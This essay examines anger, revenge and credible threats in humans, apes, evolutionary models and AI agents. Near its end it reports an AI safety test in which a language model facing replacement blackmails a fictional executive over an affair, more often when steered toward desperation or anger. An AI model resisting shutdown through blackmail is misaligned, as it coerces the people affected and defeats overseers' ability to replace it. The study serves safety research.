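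What someone does in private may be the best evidence of their real disposition. In an impunity game run by Toshio Yamagishi and colleagues, some people refused unfair offers in private. Someone who was only pretending to be easily offended would have taken the money. Researchers can learn from a private refusal, but the next proposer never sees it, so it doesn't affect the refuser's reputation.

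### Faked anger

Anger that is already visible is easier to read, and people respond to it. Reed, Peter DeScioli and Steven Pinker's 2014 paper, *The Commitment Function of Angry Facial Expressions*, is the original report of the experiment in which an actress demanded 70% of a dollar and got better offers if she looked angry. The paper treats the result as support for the idea that angry faces are honest signals. But the expression was posed, according to Medical Xpress' *Angry faces back up verbal threats, making them seem more credible* (2014), and Reed was surprised that it influenced the 870 participants even though "it was literally faked". Proposers also offered more after the angry clip when the researchers said that it showed a "typical responder" and not their own partner.

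The experiment shows that people can gain by looking angry. But the actress never had to accept or reject an offer, as van Leeuwen and colleagues point out, so the experiment can't show whether people who look angry are more likely to refuse one.

Stéphane Côté, Ivona Hideg and Gerben van Kleef got a very different result when anger was badly acted. Their paper *The consequences of faking anger in negotiations* (2013) describes two experiments, one face to face and one with video. In the second, as described in Pacific Standard's *Anger is a Valuable Negotiation Tool*, a supposed buyer told 140 undergraduates that he wouldn't pay $3,500 for a used car and offered $2,400. A third of them saw him show no emotion, a third saw him fake anger by glaring and clenching his jaw, and a third saw him really angry. When the students then named a price, those who saw real anger asked for the least, because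 he seemed tough, and those who saw fake anger asked for the most, because they didn't trust him.

So a posed expression raised offers in one experiment and backfired in the other. The simplest explanation is that Reed's actress was convincing and Côté's actor, in the fake condition, was not. To produce the "real" anger, Côté's actor recalled something that had once made him angry, so the feeling had nothing to do with the car or with whether he would walk away. Viewers could tell that the anger was real but not that it was unrelated to the negotiation. A negotiator who can become truly angry on demand therefore gets around the obstacle that Frank relied on, at least with strangers.

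Even undetected faking may hurt the faker later. *Strategic consequences of emotional misrepresentation in negotiation* reports four studies in which feigned anger brought little immediate benefit and did lasting damage. It provoked real anger in reply and reduced trust on both sides, which put at risk their willingness to carry out the deal. According to the paper's abstract, faking looks more effective in experiments where a computer program or an accomplice expresses the emotion. Reed's experiment was of this kind, and its parties also had no later dealings.

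People differ in how much they mind faked emotions. *When expressions of fake emotions elicit negative reactions* (Hideg and van Kleef, 2017) links the reaction to observers' "dialectical thinking", or how comfortable they are with contradiction. People who accept that someone may feel one thing and show another have less reason to treat the mismatch as a trick.

### Leaders who seem mad

Richard Nixon's attempt to look mad is the best-known case of a government using such a display. *Emotions* quotes him telling his aide Bob Haldeman, "I call it the Madman Theory, Bob." He wanted the North Vietnamese to believe he might do anything to end the war, even use nuclear weapons. In 1969 he warned them of severe consequences if the talks had made no progress by 1 November. In October he put American nuclear forces on a secret alert, which he hoped Soviet intelligence would notice but the American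 public would not. North Vietnam didn't give way, the deadline passed without the offensive his staff had planned, and the United States fought on until 1973.

Nixon was a calm agent imitating a hot-tempered one, and his nuclear alert showed the limits of imitation. An alert is a more drastic step than a scowl but far less drastic than nuclear war, and a leader who has no intention of using the weapons can order one just as easily as a leader who does. The alert was also ambiguous, because a foreign government that detects unusual flights may take them for an exercise, a precaution or a bluff. When the deadline passed quietly, anyone who had taken the threat seriously had reason to stop.

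In their 2020 article *The Predictable Hazards of Unpredictability*, Samuel Seitz and Caitlin Talmadge argue that such efforts usually fail, for three reasons. The target may not receive the intended message, may receive it but not believe it, or may believe the leader is mad and still refuse to give in, because a madman can't be relied on to stop once he has what he wants. Better acting would make the third problem worse, because seeming capable of anything makes a leader's threat more believable but his implied promise to stop less so.

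In a 2019 article on the madman theory, Roseanne McManus distinguishes kinds of madness by their scope. A leader who seems fanatical about one issue but otherwise sane may do well in a confrontation over that issue, because opponents expect a fight if they resist and peace if they yield. A leader who seems irrational about everything has the same problem as Schelling's guard dog, since giving in doesn't make opponents safe.

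In *Crazy Like a Fox?* (2021), McManus tested the theory statistically, using news reports to measure which leaders had a reputation for madness. The reputation harmed general deterrence, meaning that other states were more likely to challenge these leaders in the first place. In crises that had already begun, it helped or harmed depending on the circumstances. The reputation itself may not have caused these outcomes, because leaders don't acquire such reputations at random. A ruler who keeps picking fights will seem mad and will also have many enemies. But the pattern fits the case studies, and it gives little support to the idea that a general reputation for madness keeps a country safe.

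### Angry text and familiar models

A language model can write a furious ultimatum in a second or two, and can write a gracious acceptance just as easily if instructed to. Its text has no equivalent of a facial muscle that few people can control. An opponent who knows this should treat a model's anger like a scowl that anyone can fake, although people and other models may still react to it. An opponent could also be wrong to assume that a model whose text is calm has no emotion-like state, since researchers have found states resembling desperation that leave no trace in a model's text.

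Developers have better evidence. They can examine a model's internal activity while it runs and watch what it does without an audience, much like seeing Yamagishi's private refusals. Opponents usually see only the agent's messages. If a developer has published a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, anyone can inspect the model, but an opponent still has to know that the agent uses that model and that nobody has altered it. A company could announce that its negotiating agent really has a fierce temper, but it would have an obvious motive for saying so, and the announcement alone would be as easy to fake as the agent's own threats.

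An opponent may learn much more from the model's name. Copies of a model have the same weights, so they behave alike when given the same instructions and situation, apart from some randomness in how they choose words. Someone about to bargain with a known model can therefore rehearse privately with a copy. If the model refuses a particular offer 40% of the time, a hundred trial runs would normally estimate that rate to within about ten percentage points. Each copy can start with no memory of earlier offers. Nobody could do this with a person, who would remember those offers and get angrier or bored.

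This could raise observability far above what van Leeuwen's observers achieved from a photograph. It also changes what "typical responder" means in Reed's experiment. One copy's refusals are strong evidence about the next copy, but a person's angry face is weak evidence about anyone else. A model that actually refuses bad offers could therefore get better ones without displaying any emotion, as long as opponents know which model they face and have found out that it refuses.

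Rehearsal would also help a less friendly opponent. If the model accepts 30% of the money and refuses 29%, the opponent will learn to offer 30%, so the model's readiness to refuse won't get it more than that. The opponent can also try different wordings until it finds one that gets a lower offer accepted.

An important weakness of this method is that a model's name isn't enough to predict how an agent will behave. Fu, Hanaki and Wang (2026), in *Do Humans Bargain Differently with AI?*, review studies showing that bargaining behaviour differs considerably between model families, and that the same model's opening offers change with the language of its instructions. A company can also give its agent private instructions that opponents couldn't reproduce in rehearsal, or replace the model with a calmer one under the same name, which would be a new form of mimicry. Opponents would need a way to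 verify both the model and its instructions, and if they had one, an automated threat might deter them even if the agent had no temper.

### What people expect of machines

Most people who bargain with an AI agent won't practice beforehand, so they will rely on their general beliefs about machines. The older evidence suggests that they don't see a machine as something they can quarrel with. In 2003 Alan Sanfey and colleagues scanned people's brains while they received offers to split $10, some supposedly from other people and some from a computer. Participants refused unfair offers from people more often than the same offers from the computer. Unfair offers from people also produced more activity in the anterior insula, a brain region associated with disgust and other unpleasant feelings.

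Recent studies with language models fit this pattern less well. *Do people expect different behavior from large language models* (Niszczota and Antoniou, 2026) includes two experiments from 2025 in its review of earlier work. In the one by Dvorak and colleagues, people demanded more from a language model than from a person before they would accept. In the one by Borthakur and colleagues, people were more likely to refuse a disadvantageous offer from an AI system and reported more negative emotion afterwards. One difference may be that Sanfey's computer didn't represent anyone, whereas a person who sends a language model to make a greedy offer may seem to be hiding behind it.

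All these experiments are about people's anger at machines. For deterrence, it matters more whether people think a machine might refuse them. Niszczota and Antoniou come close to this question by asking whether a refusal would be acceptable. In their second experiment, 1,505 people in the United States rated how socially appropriate it would be to reject each of eleven possible offers, from nothing to the whole sum. For some participants the responder was a person, and for others it was a language model acting on a person's behalf. Participants earned a bonus if their rating matched the most common one, which gave them a reason to report the general view rather than just their own.

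The researchers had predicted that people would think a machine had less right than a person to refuse an offer. Overall, they found no significant difference. Participants rated a model's rejection of very low offers slightly less appropriate than a person's, by about 0.1 on a scale from −1 to 1, but this gap was not significant after correcting for the number of comparisons. The public therefore seems willing to accept an AI agent that turns down an insulting offer for its user.

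In the first experiment, with 1,153 people in the United Kingdom, participants judged eight of eleven ways to split money less appropriate when a language model chose them than when a person did. The recipient had no say in these splits, and the gap was largest for giving the recipient £4 out of £10. When the recipient could refuse, participants thought it more acceptable to reject a model's offer than a person's, but mainly when the offer was generous. They thought rejecting a stingy offer was equally acceptable whoever made it.

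A proposer may agree that a machine is entitled to refuse an offer and still expect it to accept. Proposers' actual offers are better evidence of what they expect, and Fu and colleagues measured these in a laboratory in Osaka. Participants bargained over 100 points with another person or with an agent running on one of OpenAI's GPT models. The first player made an offer. If the second player refused, they could make a counteroffer, and if the first refused that, the first made a final offer. With each new stage, the first player's points kept 60% of their value and the second player's kept only 40%. If both players cared only about points and reasoned backwards from the final stage, the first would offer the second 16 points and the second would accept.

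People offered more to other people than to the AI agent. They may have felt less obliged to be generous to something with no use for money, or they may have been less afraid that it would refuse. One condition in the experiment helps to separate these explanations, because the agent's earnings could affect another participant's pay. If people had offered the agent less only because nobody benefited, offers should have risen in this condition, but they didn't rise significantly. It remains possible that people were less afraid of a refusal, though this result doesn't establish it. Fu and colleagues favour a third explanation, that the first player's strong bargaining position left little room for generosity in any case.

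Responders, by contrast, were about as willing to accept an unfair offer from an AI agent as from a person, even when the agent's points went to nobody and refusing could hurt no one. Some refusals were probably just bargaining, because a responder who refused at the first stage could make a counteroffer. When the agent's earnings could benefit another participant, responders were more willing to accept its unfair offers, and the two sides reached agreement sooner.

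If people do expect machines to give in easily, they will make low offers to an AI agent until word spreads that it refuses them. Each refusal will leave both sides with nothing. Word may spread faster than it would about a person. Fu and colleagues mention that Walmart already negotiates with suppliers through AI chatbots, and suppliers who face the same system can tell each other which offers it rejects.

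## Evolution and learning as sources of retaliatory dispositions

An agent may refuse suppliers' bad offers because a programmer wrote in a rule, but a retaliatory disposition could also arise unplanned, through natural selection in animals or training in machines. Both processes favour advantageous behaviour, so it is puzzling that either would produce a habit of retaliating at a loss. Humans have this habit to some degree. Experiments on other primates help to show whether anger and revenge are enough to produce it or whether it needs something more.

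### Chimpanzees and stolen food

In *Chimpanzees are vengeful but not spiteful*, Jensen, Call and Tomasello (2007) put chimpanzees one at a time in a cage facing a sliding table of food. Each could pull a rope to collapse the table and send the food out of reach. They almost never pulled it while eating. Kenneally's *Simian crime and punishment* reports that they pulled it about 30% of the time when they could see the food but not reach it, whether or not a second chimpanzee was eating it in front of them. Live Science's *The Bright Side of Spite Revealed* reports that the rate rose to 50% when the second chimpanzee had stolen the food by sliding the table away. Jensen described the victims as "exploding black balls of rage".

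These chimpanzees got angry at theft but not at another animal's good luck. Capuchin monkeys seem to be more easily provoked. *Monkeys express spite toward those who have more* (Hathaway, 2016) describes a Yale experiment with a similar collapsing table, in which capuchins punished a partner even when it only had more food.

The revenge passes the trigger test, and the rage is some evidence that anger drove it. But it fails the cost test, because once the thief had the food, the victim could lose only the effort of pulling a rope. *Theft in an ultimatum game* (Kaiser, Jensen and colleagues, 2012) added a real cost. Chimpanzee and bonobo proposers could steal from the responder's portion, and responders could then accept what was left or refuse it. Proposers stole consistently, yet responders didn't refuse offers that left them some food.

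Chimpanzees will make an effort to see someone who has wronged them punished. In an experiment at Leipzig Zoo, one keeper fed them and another took their food away, and then a third person pretended to beat both keepers with a stick. According to the Max Planck Institute for Human Cognitive and Brain Sciences' *Vengeance is sweet and expensive*, many of the chimpanzees opened a heavy door to watch the keeper who had taken their food being beaten. However, they were only watching someone else carry out the punishment.

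### The dispute over ape ultimatum games

The researchers who studied theft also ran a standard ultimatum game with eleven chimpanzees, reported in *Chimpanzees Are Rational Maximizers in an Ultimatum Game* (Jensen, Call and Tomasello, 2007). The proposer chose between two trays of raisins and pulled one halfway. The responder could pull it the rest of the way, so that both could eat, or refuse by doing nothing for a minute. One tray always held eight raisins for the proposer and two for the responder. The other held five for each, two for the proposer and eight for the responder, the same eight and two, or ten for the proposer and none for the responder.

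Responders refused 15 of 166 offers of two raisins, or 9%. They refused 5% of these offers when the proposer could have chosen an even split and 14% when the proposer's alternative was to offer nothing. Human responders show the reverse pattern and refuse most often when the proposer has passed over a fair split. The chimpanzees also showed little anger. They had tantrums or made aggressive displays in under 2% of trials, while the same animals had done so 40% of the time when they lost food in the theft study.

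*Chimpanzees Play the Ultimatum Game* (Proctor, Williamson and colleagues, 2013) objected to this method. The responders had accepted 56% of the offers of nothing, which suggests that they didn't fully understand the game or couldn't resist pulling. Refusing also meant sitting still in front of food. People also accepted most offers when other researchers had them play a repeated game face to face and wait a minute to refuse.

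Proctor and colleagues used tokens instead. A proposer picked one of two tokens and passed it to a responder, who could exchange it for six slices of banana. One token split the slices evenly, and the other gave five to the proposer and one to the responder. When the responder had no say, the four proposers chose the even split between 0% and 17% of the time. When they needed the responder to hand in the token, they chose the even split between 58% and 92% of the time.

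No responder refused an offer. Jensen told Yong (2013), in *Do chimpanzees care about fairness?*, that this was "a fatal flaw", because the game depends on the responder's power to reject. He thought the responders had simply learned that handing tokens to humans brings food. Proctor replied that the lack of refusals made the result more striking, since the proposers may have been responding to the mere possibility of refusal. They may also have been responding to threats. One responder spat water at her partner three times and twice hit the mesh between them as the partner was about to pass a token. Such incidents were rare, and the researchers found no statistical link between threats and offers.

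The two experiments conflict less than their titles imply. They disagree about proposers, but responders in neither experiment gave up much food to punish a bad offer. *Chimpanzees and bonobos use social leverage in an ultimatum game* (Sánchez-Amaro and Rossano, 2021) fits both results. In that study, some responders had an alternative, such as two pieces of food when the proposer might offer only one. Nine apes took part in the final test. Responders used the alternative to reject unequal offers, and proposers made fairer offers when the responder had one. So apes can refuse offers, and other apes can anticipate refusal, at least when the responder gains by refusing. Apes without an alternative still had to refuse by doing nothing, which leaves Proctor's objection partly unanswered.

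Apes and young children have also retaliated when doing so required no sacrifice. In *Apes reciprocate food positively and negatively* (Benozio, House and Tomasello, 2023), a rigged apparatus made it look as if a partner had twice chosen to give the subject no food. The 12 apes then became less likely to choose an option that fed both themselves and the partner, although they would have given up nothing by choosing it. Of 24 four-year-old children whose partner had been selfish, 22 were selfish in return, a stronger reaction than the apes'.

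Animals sometimes give up a reward in protest. Proctor and colleagues cite experiments in which chimpanzees stopped taking part when a partner got a better reward for the same effort. But as *Inequity aversion in dogs* points out, refusing in such experiments usually leaves the partner's reward untouched, so it makes the outcome more unequal, as in the impunity game. Chimpanzees have therefore shown separately that they will give up rewards and that they will punish in anger. Evidence that they combine the two, giving something up to hurt an offender, is much harder to find, so anger alone evidently doesn't produce the behavior that makes a threat credible.

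### When a temper can spread

To work out which preferences natural selection would favour, economists model agents that choose whatever best satisfies their own preferences, which may include a taste for revenge. The agents' choices produce material payoffs, such as food or money. Agents with higher material payoffs leave more descendants, who inherit their preferences, and the process repeats with the next generation. A vengeful agent may enjoy revenge, but only its material payoffs affect how many descendants it has.

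In the earlier theft example, a thief gains 4 and the victim loses 4. A vengeful victim then loses another 6 to make the thief lose 10. Suppose 5% of challengers steal whatever the consequences, and the rest steal when they expect to gain. Challengers can sometimes tell whether a victim is calm or vengeful. When they can't, they go by the proportion of victims who are vengeful, and steal if it is below 40%. The table gives each type's expected loss per encounter.

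| Chance that a challenger recognises the victim's type | Vengeful victims below 40%: calm | Vengeful victims below 40%: vengeful | Vengeful victims above 40%: calm | Vengeful victims above 40%: vengeful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 4 | 10 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| 10% | 4 | 9.05 | 0.58 | 0.5 |
| 70% | 4 | 3.35 | 2.86 | 0.5 |

If challengers can't tell which victims are vengeful, calm victims always do better. When vengeance is common, calm victims are free riders, because challengers fear everyone but only vengeful victims bear the losses from retaliating against the few thieves who can't be deterred. Vengeance therefore declines, and once fewer than 40% of victims are vengeful, thieves return and vengeance dies out. If challengers can tell whether a victim is vengeful 70% of the time, vengeance spreads even when it starts out rare.

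Between those extremes, the result depends on how common the temper already is. A rare temper can spread only if challengers recognise more than about 63% of victims. Once it is common, 8% is enough to maintain it, because a challenger who recognises a calm victim among many vengeful ones will pick on that victim. Van Leeuwen's observers recognised the equivalent of about 10% from photographs, which by these numbers might preserve an established temper but couldn't establish a new one. If 10% of challengers can't be deterred, however, the 8% threshold rises to 17%, and 10% recognition would be too little even to preserve it.

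Dekel, Ely and Yilankaya reach a similar conclusion in *Evolution of Preferences* (2007), a more general model in which almost any preference can compete in games between two randomly matched players. If players can see each other's preferences, an outcome can last only if it is efficient, meaning that no other strategy would give both players more if both used it. Otherwise, newcomers could treat the existing population as it treats itself, cooperate when they recognise one another, and do better than the existing population. If players can't see preferences, an outcome can last only if neither player could get a higher material payoff by changing behaviour alone. Others can't react to a preference they can't see, so one that leads a player away from the best material choice only lowers that player's payoff. Even a very small degree of observability can destabilise some inefficient outcomes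 that would otherwise last.

*Equilibrium Vengeance* (Friedman and Singh, 2009) examines vengeance in a social dilemma where players sometimes act by mistake or misjudge whom they face. It finds two outcomes that can last. In one, only people without a taste for revenge survive, and nobody gains from cooperating. In the other, vengeful and non-vengeful people both survive and share the gains of cooperation, so vengeance benefits even people who never take revenge.

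### Reputation and fair offers

Instead of observing a person's face or temperament, others might know which offers that person has accepted before. Nowak, Page and Sigmund simulated the effect of knowing past acceptances in *Fairness Versus Reason in the Ultimatum Game* (2000). Each player had two numbers, the share it offered as proposer and the smallest share it would accept as responder. Players who earned more left more offspring, which inherited both numbers with small random changes. The population evolved towards low offers and low demands when proposers knew nothing about responders, but towards fair splits when proposers could sometimes find out which offers a responder had accepted in the past.

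A simplified version with $10 and only two possible offers, $2 and $5, shows why. Suppose everybody offers $5 and insists on getting $5. A newcomer who would accept $2 is still offered $5, so selection doesn't remove such players, and they may become common by chance. Once more than 62.5% of responders would accept $2, offering $2 pays better than offering $5. Responders who insist on $5 then get nothing because they reject the $2 offers, and they disappear.

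Now suppose proposers have a 10% chance of learning that a particular responder will accept $2, and offer only $2 when they do. A newcomer who would accept $2 then averages $4.70 instead of $5, so selection favours insisting on $5. As with vengeance, this behaviour is harder to establish than to maintain. Where everyone offers and accepts $2, a responder who insists on $5 does better only if proposers know this and respond by offering $5 in more than 40% of cases.

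Refusals can also evolve when success depends on being ahead of others. A responder who rejects $2 out of $10 loses $2 but eliminates a $6 gap. *Inequity aversion in dogs* mentions a simulation by Forber and Smead in which a spiteful strategy evolved alongside a fair one. Raihani and Bshary (2019), in *Punishment*, argue from laboratory and real-world evidence that people often punish to catch up with or overtake someone, and that punishment often provokes retaliation instead of better behaviour. A competitive punisher may reject the same offers as an angry one, but will also attack people who have done nothing wrong.

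### Guilt and envy as part of the reward

Machines don't have to wait for natural selection. In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error, and actions that bring more reward become more likely. A designer can add a term to the reward that works like an emotion. In *Theory of Mind with Guilt Aversion Facilitates Cooperative Reinforcement Learning* (Nguyen, Venkatesh and colleagues, 2020), the term is guilt, and the agent's adjusted reward is

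own reward − θ × max(0, what the partner expected − what the partner got)

where θ sets how sensitive the agent is to guilt. The agent estimates what its partner expected by keeping track of what the partner probably believes about it.

They tested this in the stag hunt, a game in which two hunters get 40 each if both hunt the stag and 20 each if both hunt hares. If they choose differently, the hare hunter gets 30 and the stag hunter gets nothing. Hunting the stag together is best for both, but hunting hares is safer, and ordinary learners can get stuck hunting hares.

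Suppose the partner expects 25. If both hunt hares, the partner gets 20, which is 5 less than it expected, so the agent's adjusted reward is 20 − 5θ. If θ is above 4, this is worse than the 0 the agent would get by hunting the stag alone. Hunting the stag is also the better choice when the partner hunts it, so a sufficiently guilt-prone agent will hunt the stag whatever the partner does. The method fails if the partner expects no more than 20, because the agent then has nothing to feel guilty about when both hunt hares. In simulations with θ set at 200, guilt-prone agents learned to cooperate more readily if they updated their estimate of the partner's beliefs.

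In *Inequity Aversion Improves Cooperation in Intertemporal Social Dilemmas* (2018), Edward Hughes and colleagues gave agents a dislike of inequality. They reduced an agent's reward when it earned less than others, which resembles envy, or more than others, which resembles guilt. Agents could give up 1 point to fine another agent 50. In a game where overharvesting destroys a shared supply of apples, agents with the envy-like penalty helped to preserve the supply by fining overharvesters. In another game, where apples grew only if agents cleaned a river, the guilt-like penalty led agents to do their share of the cleaning. An agent that fines another gives up points, but it is still maximising its adjusted reward.

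These terms differ greatly from an emotion that the agent has while it acts. Nguyen's agent calculates guilt after a game ends and uses it to revise its estimate of each action's value. It makes its next choice using those estimates, and guilt need not be active at that moment. On the cause test, guilt works more like past training that shaped the agent's behavior than like a feeling that prompts its choice.

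A designed term also lasts only as long as the designer protects it from selection. Han's *Understanding Emergent Behaviours in Multi-Agent Systems with Evolutionary Game Theory* (2022) describes evolutionary simulations of guilt by Han and colleagues. Agents with guilt had to apologise or punish themselves after enough offences, which reduced their payoffs. Agents without guilt easily displaced those that felt it towards everyone, but cooperation thrived when agents acted on guilt only towards partners who did the same. A developer who installs unconditional guilt and then keeps the highest-earning agents may therefore inadvertently remove it.

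Retaliation can also emerge without any emotional term. In *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness* (2018), Jakob Foerster and colleagues trained agents on a repeated prisoner's dilemma. Ordinary learners ended up cheating each other. Agents that took into account how their own moves would change what the other agent learned came to play tit for tat, cooperating at first and then copying the other's last move, though nobody told them to punish cheating. But this punishment benefits the agent that uses it by making the other cooperate later, so it fails the cost test, like the price wars of an ordinary monopolist.

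An agent learning from its own material reward would normally lose any habit of retaliating at a loss. In the theft example, each act of revenge brings an immediate penalty of 6 and no immediate reward. Revenge benefits the agent only if later challengers can find out that it retaliates and steal less as a result. Training against anonymous opponents who can't find this out will therefore teach the agent not to retaliate, but training against repeat opponents, or opponents that can inspect it, may teach it to do so.

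### What training might select for

*Making AIs less likely to be spiteful* (Macé, DiGiovanni and Clifton) examines whether an AI could acquire a desire to harm others. The Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group concerned with conflict between advanced AI systems, published it in 2023. The paper defines spite as an intrinsic motivation, at least under some conditions, to frustrate what others want. This definition is broader than Jensen's and includes vengefulness, the wish to harm those who have done wrong. An agent that punishes only to discourage future wrongs isn't spiteful in this sense.

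Researchers have described four ways in which training could produce spite. Training could reward spite because it works as a commitment device, or because it is a shortcut to high scores where hurting others helps an agent win. An agent could learn spite by imitating people who retaliate even when they gain nothing. A tendency that training rewarded could also spread to situations where it makes no sense.

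The clearest danger comes from scores that depend on beating others. In the theft example, if the victim does nothing, the thief ends up 4 up and the victim 4 down, a gap of 8. If the victim retaliates, the victim ends up 10 down and the thief 6 down, which narrows the gap to 4. A developer who selects agents by their margin over opponents will therefore favour revenge here even if it never deters anyone. The same scoring would favour an unprovoked attack in which the attacker lost 6 and the target lost 10, so it selects for general aggression as much as for retaliation. *Cooperative AI Competitions Without Spiteful Incentives*, from the Cooperative AI Foundation, warns that tournaments with rank-based prizes have this problem, because an entrant can rise by making another fail.

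Agents could also learn excessive vengeance without showing it during training. Suppose they learn to cooperate because each would respond to a single betrayal by never cooperating again, a strategy known as grim trigger. As Macé and colleagues point out, nobody then cheats, so nobody carries out the punishment, and training never penalises its harshness. If an agent trained this way later meets partners who make mistakes, it could start a permanent feud over one late payment or misread message.

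Macé and colleagues see a possible parallel in human revenge. They cite a review by Jackson and colleagues reporting that people choose a punishment to fit the offence more than to change future behaviour, and that they take revenge even on someone they know they won't meet again. Macé and colleagues infer that vengefulness either has spread beyond its original purpose of deterrence or has another origin. A third possibility follows from Frank's theory. A commitment device would produce revenge whether or not it was useful, so the evidence doesn't rule out deterrence as the origin.

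Their proposed remedies follow from the four routes. Developers could score agents on their own results instead of their rank, reward them for benefiting others, and leave out zero-sum games. They could also remove games like chicken, which reward a reputation for recklessness. They could filter vengeful examples out of human data, and search for situations that provoke spite so they can penalise it. It is unclear how well these remedies would work, because nobody can yet reliably predict which goals an AI will learn from its training. Habits from early in training might become lasting goals, or later training might overwrite them.

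Macé and colleagues still want agents to be able to punish uncooperative behaviour, and they accept that a less spiteful AI might get worse deals. They expect this effect to be small, because opponents often won't know how spiteful an AI is or will already have decided what to do. But the same argument weakens their first route, because if opponents can't tell that an agent is spiteful, spite is useless as a commitment device and training won't favour it for that reason. Macé and colleagues acknowledge the general point, citing Dekel and colleagues' result on unobserved preferences.

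Opponents may know an agent's habits better in training than in use, or the reverse. A developer may train an agent for millions of rounds against copies of itself, which can learn its habits thoroughly, and then release it among strangers who know nothing about it. A habit of retaliating that helped the agent in training would then make it suffer losses from revenge without deterring anyone. An agent trained against a stream of anonymous opponents would instead learn to accept any offer, and once the public could identify it, everyone could take advantage of it.

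## Emotion representations inside language models

A language model can learn angry behaviour by imitating people, even if nobody learns to fear its anger and the behaviour is never rewarded. In pretraining, the model learns to predict what comes next in an enormous amount of text, most of it written by people. An angry customer writes a different letter from a satisfied one, so inferring the writer's emotion helps the model predict the letter. In post-training, developers train the model to play one character, usually a helpful assistant. They cannot specify what the assistant should do in every situation, and the model may fill the gaps with what it learned about people in pretraining.

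*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) describes post-training as bringing out and refining one of the many characters that a model has already learned to simulate. All three work at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. The company says that human-like behaviour seems to be the default, and that it wouldn't know how to train an assistant that lacked it.

Natural selection tends to remove a temper that harms its owner more than it helps, and so does training an agent on the results of its own actions. Learning to predict text doesn't correct for this, because the model has to predict an avenger who ruins himself as accurately as one who scares off his enemies. A character the model learns from such text may therefore get angry in ways that do the character no good.

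### How the researchers found emotion vectors

Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, looked for traces of this learning inside Claude Sonnet 4.5. A language model handles text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes each token through a series of layers. At each layer, the model's activity is a long list of numbers, which can be treated as a point in a space with many dimensions. An emotion vector is a direction in that space that stands for the concept of one emotion. The researchers found these vectors in four steps:

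1. They listed 171 emotion words, such as "happy", "desperate" and "brooding". The model wrote one-paragraph stories in which a character feels each emotion, with 12 stories on each of 100 topics, or 1,200 per emotion.
2. They fed the stories back through the model and recorded its activity from the 50th token onwards, by which point the emotion should be apparent. They averaged this activity over each story and then over all the stories for one emotion.
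3. From each emotion's average they subtracted the average across all the emotions. This removes what the stories have in common, such as being short pieces of fiction, and leaves what is distinctive about, say, the angry ones.
4. They recorded the model's activity on emotionally neutral text and found the main directions in which it varied, enough to account for half of the variation. They then removed the part of each emotion vector that lay along those directions, because it probably reflected something other than emotion.

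The researchers could then measure how active a vector was at any point in a text. They could also steer the model by adding a multiple of the vector to its activity while it ran, then see what changed.

A vector obtained this way might only track vocabulary, so Sofroniew and colleagues first checked what activated it. Across a large collection of other documents, each vector was most active on passages that illustrated its emotion. In a harder test, a user wrote that they had taken the painkiller Tylenol, and only the number of milligrams changed. As the dose became life-threatening, the "afraid" vector became more active and the "calm" vector less so. The main dimension along which the vectors differed correlated with people's ratings of how pleasant each emotion is (0.81, where 1 would be a perfect match), and the second correlated with ratings of intensity (0.66). The researchers didn't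 find this surprising, since much simpler models of word meaning might show the same pattern.

The researchers next tested whether the vectors affect the model's choices. They offered the model pairs drawn from 64 activities and used its choices to score each activity with the Elo system, which rates chess players by their wins and losses. Being trusted with something important scored 2,465, and helping to defraud elderly people scored 583. Activities that activated the "blissful" vector tended to score high, and those that activated "hostile" tended to score low. Adding the "blissful" vector while the model read an activity raised that activity's score by 212 points on average, and adding "hostile" lowered it by 303. On the usual Elo scale, if the model had been choosing an activity over some alternative half the time, it would now choose it about 77% of the time with "blissful" added and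 15% with "hostile" added.

What makes the model angry matters for deterrence. When users criticised Claude in tests, for example by saying that its last answer was useless and had wasted their time, the model prepared a calm reply. But its "angry" vector became active when a user asked for help to keep young, lower-income customers spending. *Functional Emotion Without Character* (Zare, 2026) distinguishes anger at a slight to oneself from indignation at a broken norm, and Claude's reaction looks more like indignation. If an agent got angry only on behalf of others, its anger would give nobody a reason to avoid cheating it, though a handful of examples can't settle whether Claude is such an agent. Post-training may have contributed to this pattern. It reduced the activity of intense emotions such as "exasperated", and *Do bots feel bad?* (Williams, 2026) quotes the researchers as listing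 "spiteful" among the emotions that became less active.

### The blackmail test

Sofroniew and colleagues also ran a test in which anger and desperation affected a threat. *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026), Anthropic's summary of the study, describes the set-up. Claude plays Alex, an AI email assistant at a fictional company. It learns from the company's emails that another AI system is about to replace it, and that the chief technology officer in charge of the replacement is having an affair.

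The "desperate" vector first activates while the model reads the officer's emails begging a colleague to keep quiet, so it initially reflects the officer's desperation. It rises again when the model considers its own position, with seven minutes left, and chooses blackmail. It returns to normal once the model goes back to routine emails.

The researchers used an early, unreleased snapshot of Sonnet 4.5, which blackmailed the officer in 22% of runs without steering. They then steered it with several vectors:

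| Steering | What the model did |
|---|---|
| More desperate | Blackmailed more often |
| More calm | Blackmailed less often |
| Less calm | Produced extreme outbursts, such as "IT'S BLACKMAIL OR DEATH" |
| Moderately more angry | Blackmailed more often |
| Much more angry | Revealed the affair to the whole company |
| Less nervous | Blackmailed more often |
| More happy, or more sad | Blackmailed less often |

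*Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?* (Goldenberg and Gross, 2026) reports that steering with desperation and calm moved the rate between 0% and 72%. These effects are too specific to result from merely disturbing the model, because some vectors raised the rate and others lowered it. The unpleasantness of an emotion doesn't explain them either, since sadness lowered the rate and desperation raised it.

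The anger result bears most directly on threats. Blackmail is a form of compellence, and it works only while the secret is still a secret. If the blackmailer is so angry that it will expose the officer whatever he does, the officer gains nothing by complying, and the blackmailer is like Schelling's guard dog that bites passers-by as well as trespassers. Anger therefore helps this kind of threat only if the threatener is angry enough to follow through but can still wait for an answer. *Deal Me Maybe* (2026) reports a similar pattern in bargaining experiments, where angry language-model buyers got steep concessions from sellers but almost never closed a deal.

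Strong anger might be a better deterrent. If the officer had known that trying to replace the model would make it reveal his affair, he might have left it alone. But he didn't know, and by exposing him the model gave up its only means of stopping the replacement. The exposure therefore looks like retaliation against the model's own interests. However, it fails the trigger test because the extra anger came from the researchers rather than from anything the officer did.

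The moderate-anger result is also weaker evidence for Frank's theory than it first appears. The experiment measured only how often the model made threats, not whether it would have carried them out after a refusal or whether a real officer would have believed them.

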